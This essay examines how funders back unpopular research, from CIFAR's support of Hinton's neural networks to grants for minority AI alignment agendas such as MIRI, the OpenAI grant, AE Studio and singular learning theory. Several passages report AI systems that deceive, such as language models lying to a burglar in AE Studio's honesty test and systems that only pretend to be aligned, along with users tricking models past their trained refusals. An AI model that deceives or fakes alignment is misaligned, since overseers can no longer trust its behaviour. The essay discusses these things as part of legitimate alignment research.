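By 2004, Hinton was already a fellow of the Royal Society in London and the first winner of the Rumelhart Prize, a leading award in cognitive science. Neural networks also had practical uses by then, including reading checks and detecting credit card fraud. CIFAR backed a distinguished scientist in an unfashionable subject, which is much safer than backing an unknown scientist with a theory that has never worked.

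### What changed between 2006 and 2012

Skeptics of neural networks still had good reasons in 2004. Rival methods such as support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the best boundary between groups, did well on the small datasets of the time. Their training was also guaranteed to find the best solution available to the method, while neural network training was not.

Networks with many layers were especially hard to train because the correction that backpropagation sends backward through the layers often shrinks on the way. If each layer passed back a quarter of what it received, a layer ten steps back would get about a millionth of the original correction and hardly learn.

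In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around this. They trained one layer at a time to find patterns in its input without labels, then adjusted the whole network. CIFAR therefore had some new evidence when it renewed the program in 2008, though most of the field remained unconvinced.

Graphics processors then made computing much cheaper for this kind of work. Manufacturers had developed them mainly for video games, but they do many simple calculations at once, which is what neural networks require. In 2009 a Stanford team that included Andrew Ng, an early member of the CIFAR program, reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor.

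The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who built ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labeled photographs, despite advice against it. Like the work of focused research organizations, the project benefited others more than the people doing the labeling. From 2010, an annual contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in 2012 and got about 15% wrong, while other systems got about 25% wrong. Researchers who had never believed in neural networks competed on the same photographs, so they couldn't easily dispute the result.

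CIFAR's program hadn't paid for the processors or the photographs. The winning network relied on backpropagation rather than the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Hinton had largely set backpropagation aside for years while he looked for something better. In 1985 he dropped out of editing the group's main book because he thought another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, was the future. He later called that a big mistake. CIFAR's money was useful partly because it didn't tie him to a particular method. A funder that had insisted on the milestones in a 2004 plan might have paid for the wrong technique.

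### Dismissed ideas that stayed dismissed

In his interview with Do, Hinton advises researchers to look for something they think other people are doing wrong, and not to give up until they understand why they themselves are wrong. This may be good advice for a scientist with his judgment, but it has a problem as a rule for funders, because supporters of cold fusion could also say they were following it.

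His success also doesn't show that dismissed ideas often succeed. If 200 dismissed ideas each had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If each had only a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success would still be 87% (1 − 0.99^200). Hearing about one spectacular success is therefore only weak evidence that a fifth of dismissed ideas are right, rather than almost none. A funder also needs to know how many failed, but the Golden Goose Award, like most histories of science, highlights successes.

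Some failures are well known. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules about everyday life. He hoped the system would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat kept the project going until his death in 2023, even though most AI researchers had given up on the idea for long periods. Cyc found some commercial uses but never led to general common sense. Lenat and Hinton both had strong reputations, loyal colleagues and decades of patience, so those qualities can't explain why only Hinton was right.

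Large budgets did not produce better results. From 1982 the Japanese government spent more than 50 billion yen over about ten years on its Fifth Generation project to build computers that reasoned by logic. The project trained many researchers but produced no new generation of computers, as cheaper general-purpose machines overtook its specialized hardware. The idea was fashionable when the project began, so popularity does not guarantee success either.

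Even Hinton's later record is mixed. Onstad describes the excitement in 2017 over Hinton's capsule networks, which were meant to recognize objects from new angles with fewer examples. One professor said everyone had been waiting for Hinton's next great leap. But the leading systems adopted the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published the same year. Capsule networks may yet prove useful, but a funder who backed them because Hinton had been right before would still be waiting for them to succeed.

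### Would the field have revived anyway?

Other people worked on similar ideas without CIFAR's program. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Roots of Neural Networks*, the physicist John Hopfield moved to Caltech in 1980 partly for its computing facilities, and he developed neural networks there to understand the brain. In 2011, a year before the ImageNet result, a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks on graphics processors and won a contest for recognizing traffic signs. If Hinton's group had broken up in 2004, someone else would probably have shown before long that large networks worked.

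Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued more generally in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software available, not because it is better than its rivals. On this view, neural networks lost for decades partly because ordinary processors carried out operations one at a time, and won when graphics chips, made for games, happened to suit them. Google's 2012 network that learned to recognize cats in YouTube videos ran on 16,000 processors. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

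A funder could find Hooker's argument encouraging, since other good ideas may be losing now because no suitable chip exists. But the argument also implies that such ideas are hard to identify. In 1986 anyone could have predicted that computers would keep getting cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two years, it would fall about 8,000-fold by 2012. But nobody knew whether neural networks needed a thousand times more computing or a billion times more. Hooker's argument also weakens any claim that Hinton's funders had seen the merits of his theory, since its success depended partly on a lucky match with future hardware.

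CIFAR's strongest claim to credit is that it kept skilled people in the field. When processors and data became good enough, Toronto had students who knew how to use them. Sutskever, who helped win the 2012 contest, regularly attended the summer schools. Hinton told Onstad that he could pick from the best students who believed in the approach because so few other laboratories believed in it. The program may have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, though nobody can check what would have happened without it.

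Bringing AI forward by a few years for $500,000 a year would be a remarkable return if faster progress in AI is good. Hinton is no longer sure that faster progress is safe. Hemmadi reports that he is among the researchers who argue that systems smarter than people could soon threaten human existence, and Sandusky quotes him contrasting how many people work on improving AI with how many work on keeping it under control. Karnofsky counted hits by the size of their effects and left open whether each effect was good, and a funder of neural networks would have to do the same.

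### How far the comparison with alignment goes

People with unpopular ideas about AI alignment can reasonably say that they are in the same position as neural network researchers in 2004. Their field also needs a way to keep a few good people in touch with each other. CIFAR showed that annual meetings and a summer school can do this at little cost, and such gatherings can sustain a research agenda through years when it produces few results.

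CIFAR could wait for neural networks to succeed. The ImageNet result came forty years after Hinton began his doctorate, and another ten years' delay would not have been a disaster. Alignment may be more urgent, though researchers disagree sharply about how much time there is to solve it. Hinton, who had cut his estimate of when AI might match human abilities to as little as five years, was due to open CIFAR's 2024 summer school. The professor who replaced him, Sarath Chandar, told the students that a truly intelligent system could take a century. AI has improved a great deal since then, which makes Hinton's concern harder to dismiss. If a research agenda needs fifteen years and there is an even chance that dangerous systems will arrive sooner, it loses about half its expected value, unless its partial results are useful.

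Alignment also has no equivalent of the ImageNet contest, where everyone could agree whether a photograph showed a cat. Researchers disagree about what would count as an aligned system. A system that behaves well in tests might behave differently when it is more capable or has an opportunity that the testers didn't think of. A minority agenda could therefore be right and still have no result that would convince outsiders, or be wrong and look successful. Anyone could see when an image classifier was wrong, but a poor alignment method might persuade a company to release a dangerous system.

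Cheaper computing won't settle the debate over alignment research as it did for neural networks. Neural network researchers benefited from every improvement in processors. Faster chips may also help alignment researchers by letting them run more experiments, but they make the systems those researchers are trying to control more capable. Companies also had a strong reason to adopt neural networks as soon as the networks worked. They have much the same reason to adopt alignment methods that make their products more useful, but less reason to adopt methods that matter only for systems that don't exist yet.

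The precedent may even count against some minority agendas. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that improve with more computing have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. Neural networks fit that pattern, and Cyc is a good example of a method that lost. A funder persuaded by Sutton would favor alignment methods that get better as AI systems do, such as using AI to help people check other AI systems' work, and give less to small groups working on mathematical theories of agency.

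Sutton's argument is about tasks where people can measure success. More computing makes a system better at whatever its training rewards, but the worry in alignment is that the reward may differ from what people want. A method could keep improving on its test while that difference grew. Theory might help people notice the difference, and it also played a part in the history of neural networks. Minsky and Papert's mathematics identified the obstacle, and backpropagation, a mathematical method, got around it decades before computers were powerful enough.

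## What funders of minority alignment agendas have backed, and what came of it

The best-documented bet on a mathematical theory of agency is the funding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. MIRI was founded in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to MIRI (2024), one founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

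In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made technical research its main work. Researchers on its Agent Foundations agenda studied what it would mean for a machine to reason reliably. One question was how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove.

### A backer with doubts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI picked five recent results, four of which had been written up. Each write-up was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours on the agenda.

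Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. In explaining its decision, Open Philanthropy reported that the advisers thought the results amounted to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

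MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may be true of unfamiliar mathematics, but it meant Open Philanthropy could learn very little from a bad review.

The four advisers (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) had also published a paper together that June on practical safety problems in existing machine learning, a rival approach to MIRI's. But few other people could judge MIRI's work, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, was the most optimistic about it.

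Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 instead. It funded MIRI despite its objections because it was unsure of its own assessment and thought such unusual research would struggle to find other funding. It also wanted more variety in the field, credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Its published objections included that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

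It warned that it would probably stop within two or three years if the case for the research didn't improve. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very enthusiastic review of logical induction, MIRI's answer to the question about unproved statements. The reviewer was a leading machine learning researcher whom it didn't name. The method treats a machine's beliefs as prices in a market, and requires that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

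Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of most of the advisers' arguments, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A panel that averaged its reviewers' scores would probably have rejected the grant.

Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in April 2020, bringing the four grants to about $14.6 million. By then a committee was involved, and its members' combined judgments set the size of the last and largest grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020).

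### MIRI changes course

Eight months later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that its main research project had "largely failed". In 2017 MIRI had shifted most of its effort to this project, which sought a new basis for AI that didn't depend on the way today's neural networks learn. The review that persuaded Open Philanthropy was about logical induction, which MIRI was moving away from.

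General support allows this kind of change. It helped Hinton, whom CIFAR never tied to one method, but at MIRI it led to a project that failed. Nate Soares, who ran the institute, couldn't say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Other researchers can't easily find out, because MIRI kept most of the project private. MIRI did say the work was going too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

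Some of its theoretical work outlived the project. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's readers gave very mixed reviews to a draft paper by Vanessa Kosoy, who worked with MIRI. A journal published a later version in 2020. Her newer theory, infra-Bayesianism, concerns reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, which describes research the British AI Security Institute wants to fund, cites other work of hers in a request for mathematical guarantees about agents that could run on the largest computers. This citation is a modest achievement, but it means that people outside MIRI think the questions are worth funding.

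In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the long run. One reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. On this view, their failure is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved, and they resemble the physicists who shared a belief in the ether and spent decades searching for it.

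By the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven people in communications and a governance team working on a draft treaty, and it supported only a little alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year (MIRI 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares had also written a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $10 million, more than any of the four earlier grants. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that this and other gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

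MIRI's own leaders judged its main technical bet a failure, but it is harder to say whether the grants were a mistake. One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI in 2016 was that it had done good in ways nobody could have predicted, and a bestseller about human extinction would have been hard to predict. Anyone who thinks its warning is misplaced would count the book as a harm.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

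Open Philanthropy made a much larger bet in March 2017, when it gave OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, $30 million over three years. All its AI grants in 2016 had totaled about $11 million, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, and half of that went to a new center at the University of California, Berkeley.

OpenAI's research was already fashionable, and it had other rich donors. The bet was unusual because Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat in return. When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed the arrangement under which Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

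Open Philanthropy (2017) justified its grant to OpenAI more by the partnership than by what the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance. The company released ChatGPT in 2022 and is still one of the few that build the most capable systems.

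Critics see that success as the problem. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind once had a large enough lead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous, but lost that lead once it had a credible rival close behind. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip safety steps to finish first.

How much the grant is to blame for this depends on what $10 million a year changed. OpenAI had significant income from other sources, so it would probably have grown without the grant. If so, the grant also deserves less credit for any good research it paid for, and its main effect was the board seat.

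Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the directors, who included the former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to resign, and within days Altman was back and Toner had lost her seat. Critics take this as a sign that board seats never gave safety-minded directors much power. But outsiders can't know what Karnofsky argued for or prevented in his four years on the board. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did, and the public still lacks the evidence to answer.

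Karnofsky also accepted conflicts of interest in making the grant. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of these ties. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and in 2021 helped found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals and another competitor in the race that Hoffman feared.

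Karnofsky's example of hits-based giving leaves out the possibility of harm, because the worst his bold grant can do is achieve nothing. If the grant were as likely to cause 5,000 deaths as to prevent them, its expected value would be zero. An investor in a start-up can't lose more than they invested, but a philanthropist can do harm that far outweighs the size of the grant. Karnofsky has since accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI, though he thinks OpenAI has also done a number of good things.

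### Two ideas that became ordinary

Alignment researchers were interested in learning from human feedback before it had commercial uses. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, because it is hard to define a good backflip with a formula. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each, making about 900 comparisons in all. A program learned to predict their choices, and a training procedure rewarded the robot for movements that the program rated highly. OpenAI later used the same method to train language models to follow instructions, and it was one of the methods used to build ChatGPT.

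Philanthropy paid for some of this research, since OpenAI was still funded by donations in 2017. Open Philanthropy's part is doubtful, because its grant came three months before the backflip paper, when the work must have been well under way. DeepMind, which also worked on the paper, belonged to Google. Other researchers had already been training programs on human judgments for years.

Training models on human feedback is now standard, but some researchers doubt that it aligns them. AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group, argues that this training shapes a model's behavior but leaves the underlying model unaligned, so people can still trick new models into doing what they learned to refuse. Human feedback also helped turn language models into a product that millions of people wanted, which drew money into building more powerful ones. So Hoffman's complaint about the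 OpenAI grant could apply to the method too.

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network, followed a similar path. It was once a minority interest even among people worried about AI. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals outside the usual research paradigms, listed methods for understanding the internal behavior of sophisticated models among the subjects he thought especially likely to be neglected. Olah did much of the early work at Google and OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic, so AI companies paid for most of it.

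In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on interpretability and on better uses of human feedback, after researchers at AI companies had shown that both were promising. Its money probably mattered most to people outside those companies, who could now work on these subjects without joining one. The champions of both ideas worked at leading laboratories, and several of them advised Open Philanthropy, so neither is a case of a donor rescuing an outsider.

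### How present funders treat unusual ideas

The UK's Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is one of the most open competitions. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

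About 13% of applicants made the shortlist, and about 59% of those won funding. Most applications were therefore rejected in the first round, where an idea that looks infeasible to most specialists could fail before any of them examined a full proposal. However, the winners include economists and cognitive scientists, whom a panel of machine learning experts might not have thought to invite.

The project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and CIFAR, which kept Hinton's group together. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total. The AI Security Institute runs the competition, which limits the companies' influence, but the companies might be less willing to fund it again if the research concluded that they should stop building their products.

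ARIA, another backer, runs its own £59 million program, Safeguarded AI. The program's director, David Dalrymple, chose the approach himself, as a DARPA program manager would. In his plan, an AI system proposes an action, such as how to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. A separate checker compares the proposal with a mathematical model of the grid and a list of conditions that must never be violated. The proposal goes ahead only if there is a proof that it is safe or that its chance of failure is below a set limit.

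Most alignment researchers try to make the AI system itself trustworthy, whereas Dalrymple assumes it isn't. His approach depends on a good model of whatever the system can affect, which engineers have for a power grid but nobody has for a whole society.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, offered $10 million for outside research on subjects that mattered to the company's alignment team. OpenAI broke up that team the following May, after its two leaders resigned, so the program lost its internal sponsors before most of the research could have finished.

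In February 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for technical proposals in 21 areas of AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Most areas involved experiments on existing language models, but one covered the theory of why networks learn what they do, and another was for long shots at aligning superintelligence. Such ideas have their own category, so they don't have to compete on feasibility with well-planned experiments, though this doesn't guarantee them any particular share of the money.

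Groups with a track record can get money from several of these funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI won commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Because the same few funders support so many groups, a researcher rejected by one may have few others to try.

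The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a process designed to accommodate disagreement among its recommenders. Each recommender estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, given the funding it already has. A program then lets the recommenders take turns directing small sums to whichever applicant they value most at that point, and the donor can adjust the result.

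Suppose four recommenders have $1 million each. Three think a new theory of agency is worthless, and one thinks its first $400,000 would do more good than anything else. Averaging their ratings would put the theory near the bottom. Under SFF's procedure, the enthusiast gives it $400,000 and spends the rest on other projects. If someone else had already funded the theory, the enthusiast's $400,000 would go to other projects too. This comes close to giving every recommender several golden tickets, but it helps only ideas that appeal to someone SFF has chosen as a recommender.

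SFF used a different test for MIRI in 2025, offering $1.6 million on condition that other donors gave as much. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, most of it in the last week of the year. A condition like that favors a group like MIRI, which had loyal supporters after 25 years, over a new theorist without them.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often only tens of thousands of dollars, using donations from the public. A few managers award them, many to individuals with no institution behind them. This is a cheap way to find out whether someone can do the work. But someone funded for six months has to show something quickly, and will find it hard to start on a theory that needs five years.

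### AE Studio and the many-shots approach

AE Studio chooses projects because others neglect them. It argues that talent and money are concentrated in a few agendas, so it is better to try many unlikely ideas and have engineers quickly test which ones work. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that about 15 people work on this full-time, and says they build prototypes for theorists who could use engineers.

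AE Studio claims that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem in time. Even if that is right, it isn't evidence that the neglected methods are better.

Its best-known idea is self-other overlap. Some of the same brain activity occurs when people experience something and when they see others experience it, and neuroscientists have linked this to empathy. The researchers reasoned that to deceive someone, a model has to represent itself and that person differently, so reducing the difference might make it more honest. They tested this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024).

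The researchers gave language models pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else, and adjusted each model until its internal activity was more similar for the two. They then tested each model with a story in which a burglar chooses between a room with a valuable object and a room with a cheap one. The model has a reason to protect the valuable object and tells the burglar which room to enter.

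| Model size (parameters) | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The effects are large and the models lost little general ability, but lying to a burglar is a narrow test of honesty, and many people would think the lie was right. A model that stops lying in this story might still deceive someone in situations unlike its training. The results also come from AE Studio, the group that had the idea, so replication by a team that doubts the idea would be more valuable than another success from AE Studio.

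AE Studio particularly wants methods that make a model more capable as well as safer. Companies would adopt such methods without pressure, as they adopted training on human feedback. But the methods would also speed up AI progress, and critics raised the same objection to the OpenAI grant.

Trying many ideas works only if the tests reliably screen out the useless ones. If AE Studio tried 30 ideas, each with an independent 2% chance of being right, it would have a 45% chance of at least one success. But if useless ideas passed the early tests 10% of the time, about three of them would pass, compared with an average of 0.6 ideas that work. About five of every six apparent successes would be false.

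### Singular learning theory

Another unusual agenda starts from pure mathematics. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains why training settles on one solution when many others fit the data about as well. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient (λ), measures a solution's complexity by how precisely its settings have to be tuned.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, x and y. If its error is x² + y², the settings that keep the error below a small limit form a disc, and reducing the limit a hundredfold reduces the disc's area a hundredfold. If the error is only x², y can be anything, and the same change reduces the area only tenfold. The area is proportional to the limit raised to the power λ, so λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A lower λ means a simpler solution that is easier to find.

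In Watanabe's theory, learning from n examples favors the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose one solution has an error 0.01 lower than another's but a λ that is 5 higher. With 1,000 examples, its lower error reduces the total by 10 and its higher λ raises it by about 35, so learning favors the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the increase is about 46, so learning favors the more accurate one. A model could therefore change how it works quite abruptly as it sees more data, and people worried about alignment would like to know when that will happen.

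Researchers have now applied this to small, real networks. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ while training two small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Training fell into distinct periods, and changes in λ coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behavior. In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to a slight change in the data, and used them to identify working parts of a small language model.

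UK AISI asks whether measures like λ could predict when a model will become more capable or less honest, and whether susceptibilities could show which changes to the training data would produce a desired change in behavior. Nobody has demonstrated either use on a large commercial system. Watanabe's formula also describes an idealized form of learning that differs from the procedure engineers use to train networks, so the theory may not apply to those networks.

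Unlike MIRI's project, this agenda studies actual neural networks, so researchers can check its predictions during an ordinary training run. If λ repeatedly failed to give useful warnings as models grew, the agenda's supporters would have to explain why.

### Measuring success

Funders and researchers disagree about which of these bets have paid off because they measure success differently. Human feedback is the field's biggest hit if success means adoption. It hardly counts by the standard of MIRI's leaders, who think nothing the field has produced comes close to what smarter-than-human systems will require. AE Studio wants companies to adopt its methods, but it also considers human feedback a failure at the main task.

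There are also too few cases to estimate a success rate. If one agenda in twenty eventually succeeds, a group of eight would contain no successes about two-thirds of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). The documented cases aren't a fair sample either. MIRI's record is unusually complete because Open Philanthropy and MIRI both published their doubts, while a researcher who got one small grant and gave up leaves little behind to study.

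Most of the programs are too new to judge. CIFAR's neural network group needed eight years to reach the ImageNet result, and the Alignment Project opened only in 2025. The one clear forecast from the early years came in 2016, when the advisers said MIRI's agenda would be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, and progress since 2016 has made that outcome look far more likely.

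## How to decide which neglected alignment ideas to fund

Funders can't yet tell from results which alignment bets were wise, so they have to choose new ones by other means. Some people fear that the popular methods will all fail for the same reason, so they would spread money across many unpopular ones. Others think time and experienced researchers are too scarce for that, so they would concentrate on experiments that produce results quickly.

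### Shared failures and quick answers

Nuclear engineers use several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same principle to alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as one safeguard would alone, so the other nine add no protection.

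Dung and Mai considered seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a system that only pretends to be aligned. Companies can easily add three of the methods to today's systems: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often favor a method whose failures are unrelated to those of the others, even if it fails more often.

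Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their ratings are shaky. One method they rate is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result. Their table lists no problems with deceptive or colluding systems for this method, but elsewhere they write that it may have both.

The best argument against funding a broad range of methods is that a method may avoid the popular methods' problems only because nobody has made it work on a powerful system. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification, and they expect companies to avoid methods that would put them behind their competitors. An independent safeguard adds no protection if nobody uses it. Spreading money over many such methods could also leave each with too few capable people to test whether it works.

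Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic make part of the case for concentrating funding. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. They value problems where a score shows whether a method worked, because researchers can then improve the method quickly. They hope AI systems will take over this measurable work so that people can pursue vaguer, riskier problems.

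Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that much of this work is most useful if AI that transforms society is more than 15 years away, but the forecasts he cites give a 25–75% chance that it will arrive within five to ten years. He reaches a different conclusion from Anthropic's, however, and would put more money into persuading governments to adopt safety rules, partly because several grantmakers already look for neglected technical ideas.

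Theory can also drift when there is nothing to test it against, as may have happened with MIRI's private project. But quick feedback helps only if it measures the right thing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why this is difficult in alignment research. Developers can make an AI system more capable by testing its abilities and adjusting its training. But nobody can safely test whether a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real danger.

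Experts may all make the same mistake when judging alignment ideas. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be a disaster. A program with many quick successes could therefore make a company confident in a dangerous system.

### Dividing the researchers

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) studied a general version of this disagreement in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or guess with the help of physical models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays and the method fails, no one finds the structure.

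Kitcher treated a method's chance of success as a curve that rises as more people work on it and flattens toward a maximum. If the maximum is p, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people, then n people have a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success. The community does best when one more person would raise either method's chance of success by the same amount. If both methods have the same k, and the maximum is p₁ for the likelier method and p₂ for the other, this happens when (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k of the N people work on the likelier method.

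Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 alignment researchers can join either a mainstream program with a maximum chance of success of 30% or a minority program with a maximum of 3%, and that k is 0.05 for both. The formula puts 73 people in the mainstream program and 27 in the minority one. The hundredth mainstream researcher would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first minority researcher would add about 0.15. Compared with putting everyone in the mainstream program, the split raises the overall chance from 29.8% to 31.4%. This modest gain doesn't require anyone to think the minority program is likely to work.

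The same formula supports concentration when people are scarce. With 46 researchers or fewer, it puts everyone in the mainstream program.

Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people join. Suppose a funder has 20 researchers and ten agendas, each with a maximum chance of success of 3%. If the first few people make the most difference, as in the formula above, putting two on each agenda gives a 2.8% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.9% for putting all 20 on one. But suppose the first few people add little and an agenda needs all 20 to reach its maximum. On Kitcher's curve for such cases, two people give an agenda less than 3% of its maximum chance, so spreading the researchers gives a 0.8% chance of at least one success, compared with 3% for putting them all on one agenda.

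A mathematical theory may need only two people and enough time, while a new way to train large models probably needs a team. Before dividing its money among projects, a funder should ask each applicant what the smallest useful group would be.

Researchers may not divide themselves well between programs without help. Kitcher thought ambition could spread them out, because a scientist in a crowded field has to share the credit with more people. He knew this can fail, and it does in the example of 100 researchers. If a random member of the successful program wins a prize, each of 100 mainstream researchers has about a 0.30% chance of winning it. The first to leave for the minority program would have about a 0.15% chance, so nobody leaves. A grant that pays people to join the minority program can change that.

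Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found another reason for crowding. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. When every scientist could see what all the others were doing, they divided themselves sensibly between the two. When they could see only their neighbors, they overestimated how much they would add to the easy project and crowded onto it. When their view was shortest, nobody chose the harder project.

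Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that anyone can know the curves in Kitcher's model. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, could never have found the real principles of combustion, however many there were. A figure such as 3% therefore describes how much a community is willing to bet, and researchers will disagree about it.

Alignment also violates Kitcher's simplifying assumption that everyone can recognize a correct answer. If a mainstream method appears to work but doesn't, funders may stop paying for the minority program just when they need it. This is a reason to keep a few people on a minority program even after researchers on a rival program announce success.

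Changing the division of labor also takes time. According to *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, so well-planned training and recruitment are important. A funder who wants 27 people on a minority agenda in five years may have to start paying for students now.

### Ten agendas or one bet

Suppose next that a funder can fully staff ten agendas, each with a 3% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.97^10). But suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being true, and each agenda has a 10% chance of success if the assumption holds. Each still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 19.5%.

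| Agendas, each with a 3% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten, with unrelated assumptions | 26.3% |
| Ten, in two groups of five with one assumption per group | 23.1% |
| Ten, all with the same assumption | 19.5% |
| Twenty, all with the same assumption | 26.4% |

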